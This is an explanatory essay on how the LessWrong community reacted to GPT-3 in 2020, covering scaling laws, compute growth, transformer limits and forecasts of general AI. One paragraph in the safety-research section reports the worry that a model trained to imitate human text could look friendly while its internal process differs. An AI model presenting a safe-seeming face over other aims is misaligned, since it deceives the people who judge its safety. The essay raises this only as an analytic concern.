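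GPT-3 was already more than a third of the way to the crossing point. One commenter asked whether it had almost reached the limit, and Jones was puzzled that nobody else had brought this up. Gwern replied that the crossing point was very vague and could be anywhere from 10,000 to 1,000,000 petaflop/s-days. Gwern expected the crossing to come much higher because GPT-3 was still exactly on the curve and had a context twice as long as in the original experiments, which gave it more to learn from. This was a generous reading, since the paper had allowed for anything from 1,000 to 100,000, and one model on the curve was not enough evidence of where the curve would end.

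The problem largely went away when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found a better way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. They trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan and colleagues had mostly used small models, and had used the same learning-rate schedule regardless of the length of the training run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be.

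To test the new recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat GPT-3, which had 2.5 times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used almost twice GPT-3's compute, so the fairer comparison is with DeepMind's Gopher. Chinchilla also beat Gopher, which used the same compute and had four times as many parameters.

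If data grow with the square root of compute, the data limit in Kaplan's formula falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the predicted loss, so the two cross only at a far larger amount of compute. Gwern had been right to expect more room for scaling, but using it depends on finding more text. Under the new recipe, a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute needs about 33 trillion tokens, three times what Jones had allowed. The commenter who brought up the limit had said that data, not compute, would be the constraint, and Hoffmann and colleagues also expected large, high-quality datasets to play a key role in further scaling.

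### Why Google had not already done it

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, so one commenter wondered why the company hadn't already trained such a model, or whether it had and was keeping quiet. Gwern thought it hadn't, because its researchers did not believe in the scaling hypothesis. He considered Google Brain, one of its AI groups, too practical and short-term to gamble on it. DeepMind, which Google's parent company also owned, expected to reach AGI by reproducing the human brain module by module, and each module would need its own invention. OpenAI could not win that way with less money and fewer people, so it had bet on scaling, as a startup would. In Gwern's view, competitors could easily afford to copy OpenAI but lacked "the courage of their convictions", and would not admit their mistake until it was too late.

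Gwern inferred these beliefs largely from the groups' publications and funding. Other commenters had simpler explanations. They pointed out that Google was not ignoring size, since it had taken only half a year to build T5, a model about eight times the size of GPT-2, and had recently tested a translation system with 600 billion parameters. Google might just have had no use for GPT-3. Someone there would have to approve spending about $15 million on a system that probably cost much more to run than Gmail's text prediction and might not be much better, and improved designs could be a wiser investment. Gwern answered that better numerical representations of text for search and advertising would be worth billions to Google.

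Another commenter asked whether there was a 30% chance that Google was right and extra scale would not repay its cost, at least for the next five years. Someone replied that the chance was at least that high, but that a company would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70%.

When a reader asked for an update in 2022, Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had both "moved enormously towards scaling", DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Facebook's AI laboratory was harder to judge, since it kept buying hardware while its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, scoffed at scaling. Google had always had a large enough budget and moved only after the evidence changed, which supports Gwern's view that lack of belief in scaling had been the main obstacle. But Google Brain and DeepMind changed course within two years, so they were less stubborn than Gwern had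 described.

### Should LessWrong have spread the argument?

When one reader offered to share the discussion on Reddit and Hacker News, another worried that if only disbelief was holding Google back, persuading it could start a race. Gwern's comment amounted to a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI, a company the worried reader considered more altruistic than most. Someone replied that technology executives could easily have the same thought, especially now that OpenAI had shown its API. Another commenter doubted that the thought would be enough, since carmakers had known for 15 years that electric cars were the future and had still been slow to switch.

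The post had already spread. The technology site Slashdot carried an extract by 28 July, and readers there mostly thought GPT-3 was overhyped.

A LessWrong moderator later promoted the post to the site's "curated" selection, which goes out to more readers, after weighing the risk that it would encourage companies to scale up without concern for safety. The moderator argued that many machine learning researchers already held this view, so keeping quiet would achieve little, while a clear account could help people coordinate. The moderator also thought that the post emphasized safety more than the next one on the subject probably would, and that promotion would mainly reach people who cared about safety, since the post had already reached a wider audience through Hacker News.

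The first reason is hard to reconcile with Gwern's claim that Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling. Jones also later found that few others had reacted to GPT-3 as strongly. The last reason is better, because by then the moderator could do little to contain the argument. The companies also responded slowly, so the post probably did not set off a rapid race.

### What happened to the forecast

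Nine months after the post appeared, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a training run anywhere near 100 times GPT-3's compute. Google had published a model with far more parameters, but it used only some of them on each token, so training it took much less compute than its size suggested.

Jones agreed, called the post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" Jones's fears. Jones had mistakenly treated a strong personal reaction to GPT-3 as typical. Jones had dropped everything to move into AI safety but knew of no one else who had, even among people who might have been expected to. Jones still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than expected, which Jones was "not unhappy about".

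Jones still saw a substantial chance of a training run with ten times GPT-3's compute within 18 months, the longest period that "measured in months" could reasonably mean. This forecast was also too optimistic. In March 2022, 20 months after the post, none of the leading models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed had used even three times GPT-3's compute. The following month, Google's PaLM used about eight times as much as GPT-3.

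The research institute Epoch AI estimates how much compute developers used to train published models. Its figures show when the larger training runs took place, compared with a baseline of 3.14 × 10²³ operations (FLOP) for GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | $40 million |
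| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 159 | $30 million |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,465 | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,600 | $490 million |

The first known run above 100 times GPT-3 was therefore Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, more than 40 months after Jones's post. Google was one of the companies Jones had named. The first above 1,000 times was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 was also the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. These dates could be somewhat late, because companies train models before they announce them and often withhold the details. The estimate for Gemini is also imprecise, but it would have to be more than a third too high to put the model below 100 times GPT-3.

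The costs support Jones's claim about affordability. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the costs for GPT-4 and Gemini, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run. Its estimates come to about $165 per petaflop/s-day for GPT-4 and $52 for Gemini, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 comes to about $85. All three are between Jones's figures of $25 and $1,000.

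Chips improved in performance per dollar after 2020, so these prices are lower than a company would have paid then. Cottier and colleagues assumed an improvement of about 38% a year, which would make Gemini's computing about three times as expensive at the time of Jones's post. At that price, a training run with 100 times GPT-3's computing would have cost less than $60 million. Staff and failed experiments would have added to the cost, and a company without the chips would have had to buy or rent them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, close to the billion dollars that Jones had thought a large company could easily find.

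Jones was wrong about the timing, and how the increase happened matters as much as the delay. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, whereas an overhang suggests a sudden jump once somebody notices the opportunity. At fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 34 months and a thousandfold increase a little over four years, which is close to what happened. Training costs rose about 3.5 times a year, so most of the growth came from spending more money, as Jones had said companies could. Companies raised their spending in steps, and many first had to catch up with GPT-3. Epoch AI counted only two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but over 40 released in 2023.

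Jones had also considered what would follow a thousandfold increase. If the resulting model was obviously better than people at a wide range of economically useful work, investors would pour in money until the largest models took up a substantial share of the world economy. If it wasn't, Jones hoped that progress would slow to the pace of the 2010s. Grok-3 and Grok 4 did not clearly meet the condition for the first outcome. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reported that evaluators had not found Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that Grok 4 lacked other companies' improvements in training methods, which gives some support to the commenters who had wanted Google to look for better designs.

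But spending did not slow down. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Industry-wide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is about ten times the combined budget from which Jones had thought a billion dollars could be spared.

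## Could a larger GPT become general AI, and how soon?

Jones did not know whether the much larger model companies could afford would be generally intelligent or only better at writing. Two other members had given opposite answers in the four days before Jones's post.

### Orthonormal's stages

In 2019 orthonormal thought AGI might need one more trick for reasoning. GPT-3 changed this view, and in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, posted on 26 July 2020, orthonormal wrote that transformative AI might need "zero more cognitive breakthroughs", and that "basically, GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it".

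Orthonormal compared the GPT models to children, who acquire abilities in a rough order. As the models grew, they mastered grammar, then sensible content, then tone, and they stayed coherent for a phrase, then a sentence, then a paragraph. Orthonormal thought causal reasoning and planning might be later stages that a larger model with the same design would reach, but was very unsure how much larger it would have to be.

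The analogy is a good reason not to assume that a missing ability will stay missing, but it can't be used to predict how large a model must be to reach the later stages. Psychologists know the stages of childhood because they have watched many children complete them, but nobody had watched a GPT learn to plan. Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later divided the training of a transformer language model into stages, each linked to changes in its behavior (*Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*). This gives the idea some support, though these were stages in one model's training, not differences between small and large models.

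One of orthonormal's pieces of evidence was a poem that GPT-3 had memorized, the same problem as with the *Howl* samples. An unusually good sample deserves extra suspicion, because people tend to copy good poems onto the web, and outsiders could not search GPT-3's training data to check for copies. The thesis relied heavily on comparing samples, though not on this poem alone.

Two weeks later another member asked for numerical forecasts in *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?* (2020). One forecast in the discussion was a 90% chance of transformative AI before 2025, but only if orthonormal was right about GPT-6 or GPT-7 and a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 appeared within months. On that schedule, something like GPT-4 would have existed by the end of 2020. No model that large appeared in time, so the forecast can't be tested.

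### What Byrnes thought a transformer could not do

On 23 July, Steven Byrnes (2020) argued in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* that the Transformer design itself might be unsuitable for general AI. Byrnes, who was studying AI safety and neuroscience in his spare time, had so little confidence in the argument that he almost deleted it. In 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume that he still agreed with it.

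Byrnes first argued that a neural network can in principle imitate any other algorithm, but may do so too slowly to be practical. His example was Monte Carlo tree search, a way of planning by exploring promising sequences of moves. DeepMind's engineers programmed it into AlphaZero, their game-playing system, rather than leaving the network to discover it. A network that did discover it might have to imitate a serial computer on parallel hardware, then imitate a parallel search on that serial computer. Byrnes guessed that this could be a million times slower.

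A common answer to such worries was AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that exploit computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Byrnes agreed, but pointed out that a general method can still be the wrong one. For example, the simplest kind of neural network cannot do what a transformer does, however much computing power it gets.

He then proposed what general intelligence might require. Most programs that read handwritten digits go straight from the pixels to an answer. An alternative program has ten models, one for how people write each digit, and picks the model that best explains the image. Byrnes believed that the neocortex, the outer layer of the human brain, does something similar with a vast number of small models that it can combine. He thought that understanding something means searching for a combination that fits. For example, the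 models for "purple" and "jar" fit together, while those for "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other.

This kind of search improves with time, as when someone stares at a picture until a camouflaged animal appears. It also lets people work forwards. They can fairly easily learn what happens when they differentiate both sides of an equation, but learning to name the right first step of any proof on sight is almost impossible. Search also lets a student learn a concept such as quantum capacitance from one or two good explanations, because few interpretations fit the physics the student already knows.

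Byrnes thought GPT-3 had learned to approximate this search, with each of its 96 layers doing roughly one step. He strongly believed that it had human-like concepts and could combine them, but he expected the approximation to be less capable than the real search. Because the number of layers was fixed, the model could not search for longer when a problem was harder. It would also need many examples to add a concept permanently to its parameters, so it could not build on new ideas as a scientist does. He also thought, with less confidence, that it might behave strangely in unfamiliar situations.

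### The replies

Critics quickly raised objections to the argument about efficiency. One cited MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, which led to a long dispute over whether MuZero's planning counted as Monte Carlo tree search. The more important objection was that researchers had already built networks that learned to plan internally without running a million times slower. Longer training could also teach a network much of what a search would have found. After Gwern objected, Byrnes narrowed the claim to say that any particular design will be unable to do some things efficiently. The narrower claim is hard to deny, but it gives no reason to think that transformers lack something AGI needs.

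Another critic argued that a transformer does learn as it reads. Its attention mechanism recalculates for each input how much each token should influence the others, and the critic treated these numbers as temporary parameters. Byrnes thought this confused two meanings of "weights". He already accepted that GPT-3 could adapt quickly to a prompt, but doubted that it could get far beyond familiar concepts that way.

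The best reply, about the fixed number of layers, came from a commenter who had seen GPT-3 get a question wrong and then answer it correctly when the prompt encouraged it to talk the problem through. A model rereads what it has written, so it can use its output as a scratchpad. Byrnes conceded that this helped to some extent, but suspected that the model might use 30 layers just to recover the idea it had written down and have too few left to build on it. Someone asked why the other 66 layers, or the extra layers of a bigger model, would not be enough. Byrnes answered that inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, many of which depend on earlier ones, and that there had to be some limit. He allowed that "maybe all bets are off" if a transformer had recurrence, meaning that it could feed its results back into itself.

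Writing notes and rereading them is a form of recurrence, so Byrnes had come close to stating the weakness in his own argument.

Other commenters proposed letting the model send commands to a computer, which would do the calculations that a network does badly. One commenter bet that the first AGI would contain a GPT-like module, which would be critical to its performance but would "not be 'the whole story'".

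### The forecasts

In August 2020 Ben Pace, Daniel Kokotajlo and a colleague from Ought, which was building a forecasting tool called Elicit, invited members to draw their timelines as probability distributions. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, had prompted the idea by publishing his 2020 forecast beside his 2015 one. Fourteen people took part in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020). Weighted by votes, their combined distribution had a median of June 2047.

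Their methods had little in common. A member called datscilly started from the age of the field. AI research began at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, 64 years earlier, and datscilly assumed an even chance that it would take at least as long again to succeed. The rule gives

P(AGI within t years) = t / (64 + t)

and therefore a 25% chance within 21 years, and a 50% chance by 2084. It ignores everything that happened after 1956. datscilly combined it with a second estimate, for the case in which the current kind of machine learning was enough, which put the middle half of the probability between 2028 and 2045.

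Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, broke that case into steps. He gave a 3/4 chance that developers could build a language model with human-level language ability, 2/3 that they could then add vision, and 1/2 that they could then add the ability to act:

3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4

If all three worked, Perez expected AGI around 2029. He gave the remaining 75% probability to scenarios that needed several fundamental breakthroughs, and spread most of it evenly over the rest of the century. When Ought replaced that even spread with datscilly's distribution, Perez's median moved from 2046 to 2040, although his view of scaling had not changed.

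Kokotajlo expected AGI soonest, with a 39% chance before 2030 and a median in late 2034. He reasoned that if another 100,000-fold increase in compute was enough for AGI, someone would probably build it within about five years. Samuel Dylan Martin gave only a 5% chance before 2030. Drawing on a list by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he treated language comprehension as one of several separate problems, along with cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action and managing one's own thinking. He thought a GPT that mastered language would still lack the last two. Kokotajlo objected that existing trends led to something like a GPT-5 that matched people on almost all text tasks within three years, though GPT-5 was not released until five years later.

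A reader worked out a fair bet between them. The average of 39% and 5% is 22%, so Martin would pay $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it didn't. Martin accepted, but Kokotajlo said the bet was worthless to him because if he won, he would either be dead or have much less need for money.

The best-known forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) on 18 September. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, using biological quantities as guides. These ranged from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up to the computation in all of animal evolution. She gave these "anchors" a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Better algorithms reduce the requirement R over time, while cheaper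 chips and larger budgets raise the amount C that a developer can afford. The forecast for any year t is then

P(transformative AI by t) = P(R(t) ≤ C(t))

Cotra recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the model gave about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

One admirer, writing on the LessWrong page for Cotra's draft report, compared the report to a climate model and other forecasts to merely extending a temperature graph. Someone who thought data mattered more than compute could change the inputs and keep the framework. This flexibility is useful, but it means the forecast depends heavily on the inputs chosen. The same admirer thought Cotra's estimate of the compute required was much too high, and so expected transformative AI sooner.

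In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, posted on 18 December, Lukas Finnveden plotted the GPT-3 paper's benchmark results against the models' loss, then used the scaling laws to estimate how much compute would bring the scores close to their maximum. GPT-3 performed roughly as the smaller models' results predicted. Near-maximum scores seemed to need at least 1,000 times more compute, and more likely 100,000 to a million times more if developers simply scaled up the same approach. This forecast was the most closely tied to measurements of GPT-3, but it covered only benchmark scores, and a model can do well on benchmarks without being able to do most people's jobs.

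### Who changed their mind

Several forecasters stated what they had believed before or revised their numbers afterwards.

| Forecaster | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2034 (2020) | 2030 (2021) |
| Ajeya Cotra | about 2050 (2020) | about 2040 (2022) |
| Matthew Barnett | 2079 (2020) | about 2060 |
| Rohin Shah | about 2040 (2019) | about 2045 (after 2020) |

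Most forecasters moved their estimates earlier, but Shah's updated median was still five years later than the one he held before GPT-3, because Cotra's report had persuaded him to expect a longer wait. Kokotajlo moved his median earlier but lowered his probability for 2020–2025, because he had learned that very large training runs need new chip factories as well as money.

GPT-3's own influence is harder to isolate. One participant said it had mattered mainly by prompting more careful thought about timelines, and Adele Lopez believed that many people had reacted to it too strongly. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a review by the organizers, counted only two people, Pace and Perez, who said in the thread that they had changed their forecasts. Perez had raised his probability of no AGI by 2100 from 5% to 15%. The fourteen participants were volunteers who defined AGI in slightly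 different ways, so their forecasts cannot show that the whole forum changed its view.

Votes show only that members were paying attention. Of 50 posts published between 22 and 27 July, the three with the most points and comments were all about whether scaled-up GPTs could become general or transformative AI: Jones's (266 points, 106 comments), orthonormal's (140 points, 72 comments) and Byrnes's (117 points, 40 comments). The next highest-scoring post, about social norms, had 92 points. But the scores include votes cast in later years, and established members' votes count for more. Members also upvote posts that they find interesting but wrong. Byrnes and orthonormal reached opposite conclusions and got similar scores, so the scores can hardly measure agreement with either.

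### What safety researchers should work on

If orthonormal was right, much existing safety research addressed the wrong kind of AI. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* complained that this research would help make "a hypothetical kind of AI safe", when companies were building a different kind. Researchers used the term "prosaic" alignment for work on getting the existing kind of AI to do what people intend.

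Someone replied by imagining a group that had tried in 2010 to make that year's leading AI designs safe. They thought most of its results would have been useless by 2020, and it might have become a laughingstock by 2015. But it might have attracted talent and money early and switched to deep learning in time. Another commenter thought such a group could at least have built lasting datasets, such as ones of human preferences.

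Another reply listed four reasons an individual researcher might continue with other work. They might doubt that existing methods would lead to AGI. They might think that if those methods did, safety would be so hopeless that it was better to prepare for scenarios where AGI took longer. Retraining could also make them less productive for a long time, and there were few well-defined projects to move to. These last two reasons were strong in 2020 but would weaken as more people entered the field. The second is the most dangerous, because someone who accepts it stops working on the outcome they consider most likely.

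Orthonormal also doubted that learning to imitate humans would make a model safe. Gurkenglas's plan to simulate a crowd of safety researchers relied on roughly that assumption. Training rewards a model for producing the words a person would write, whatever process inside the network produces them. Friendly text is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, though this does not show that the model would be dangerous.

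Some researchers changed direction. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* quotes Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked on safety at the AI company Anthropic, writing in July 2021 that prosaic alignment "might be the only kind we get". It also describes how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky, publicly shifted toward transformers after years of work on more abstract theory.

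### The questions in late 2026

OpenAI has now released models called GPT-6, but their release does not test orthonormal's forecast. If each new number had meant a hundredfold increase in parameters, as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-3, GPT-6 would have a million times as many parameters as GPT-3. No known training run has come close to that. Developers also train today's models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions, and give them tools such as web search and the ability to run code, so the models' success cannot show that training a larger network to predict more text would have been enough.

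Later evidence counts heavily against Byrnes's limit on reasoning. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the lowest total weight. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes the three scientists' statement that GPT-6.2 Astra had supplied the main ideas. Those ideas went much more than a step or two beyond familiar concepts. Models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the scratchpad was the right answer to the fixed number of layers.

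Byrnes's worry about permanent learning has held up better. A model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, and in 2026 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog, still cited Byrnes for the view that imitation learning cannot produce a system that keeps learning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task taken from its own work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. The commenter who expected a GPT-like module inside a larger system described these models better than either Byrnes or orthonormal.

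Cotra's framework has also held up better than her dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander called her report "incredibly prescient" and said it got the scaling hypothesis right and predicted the AI boom. But by 2022 Cotra had already revised her median to a date ten years earlier, and many forecasters now expect AGI even sooner.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group Kokotajlo founded, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Other specialists disagree with this forecast, and it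 is not independent support for the one Kokotajlo made in 2020. In a debate that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, only seven years earlier than the LessWrong thread's median for AGI.
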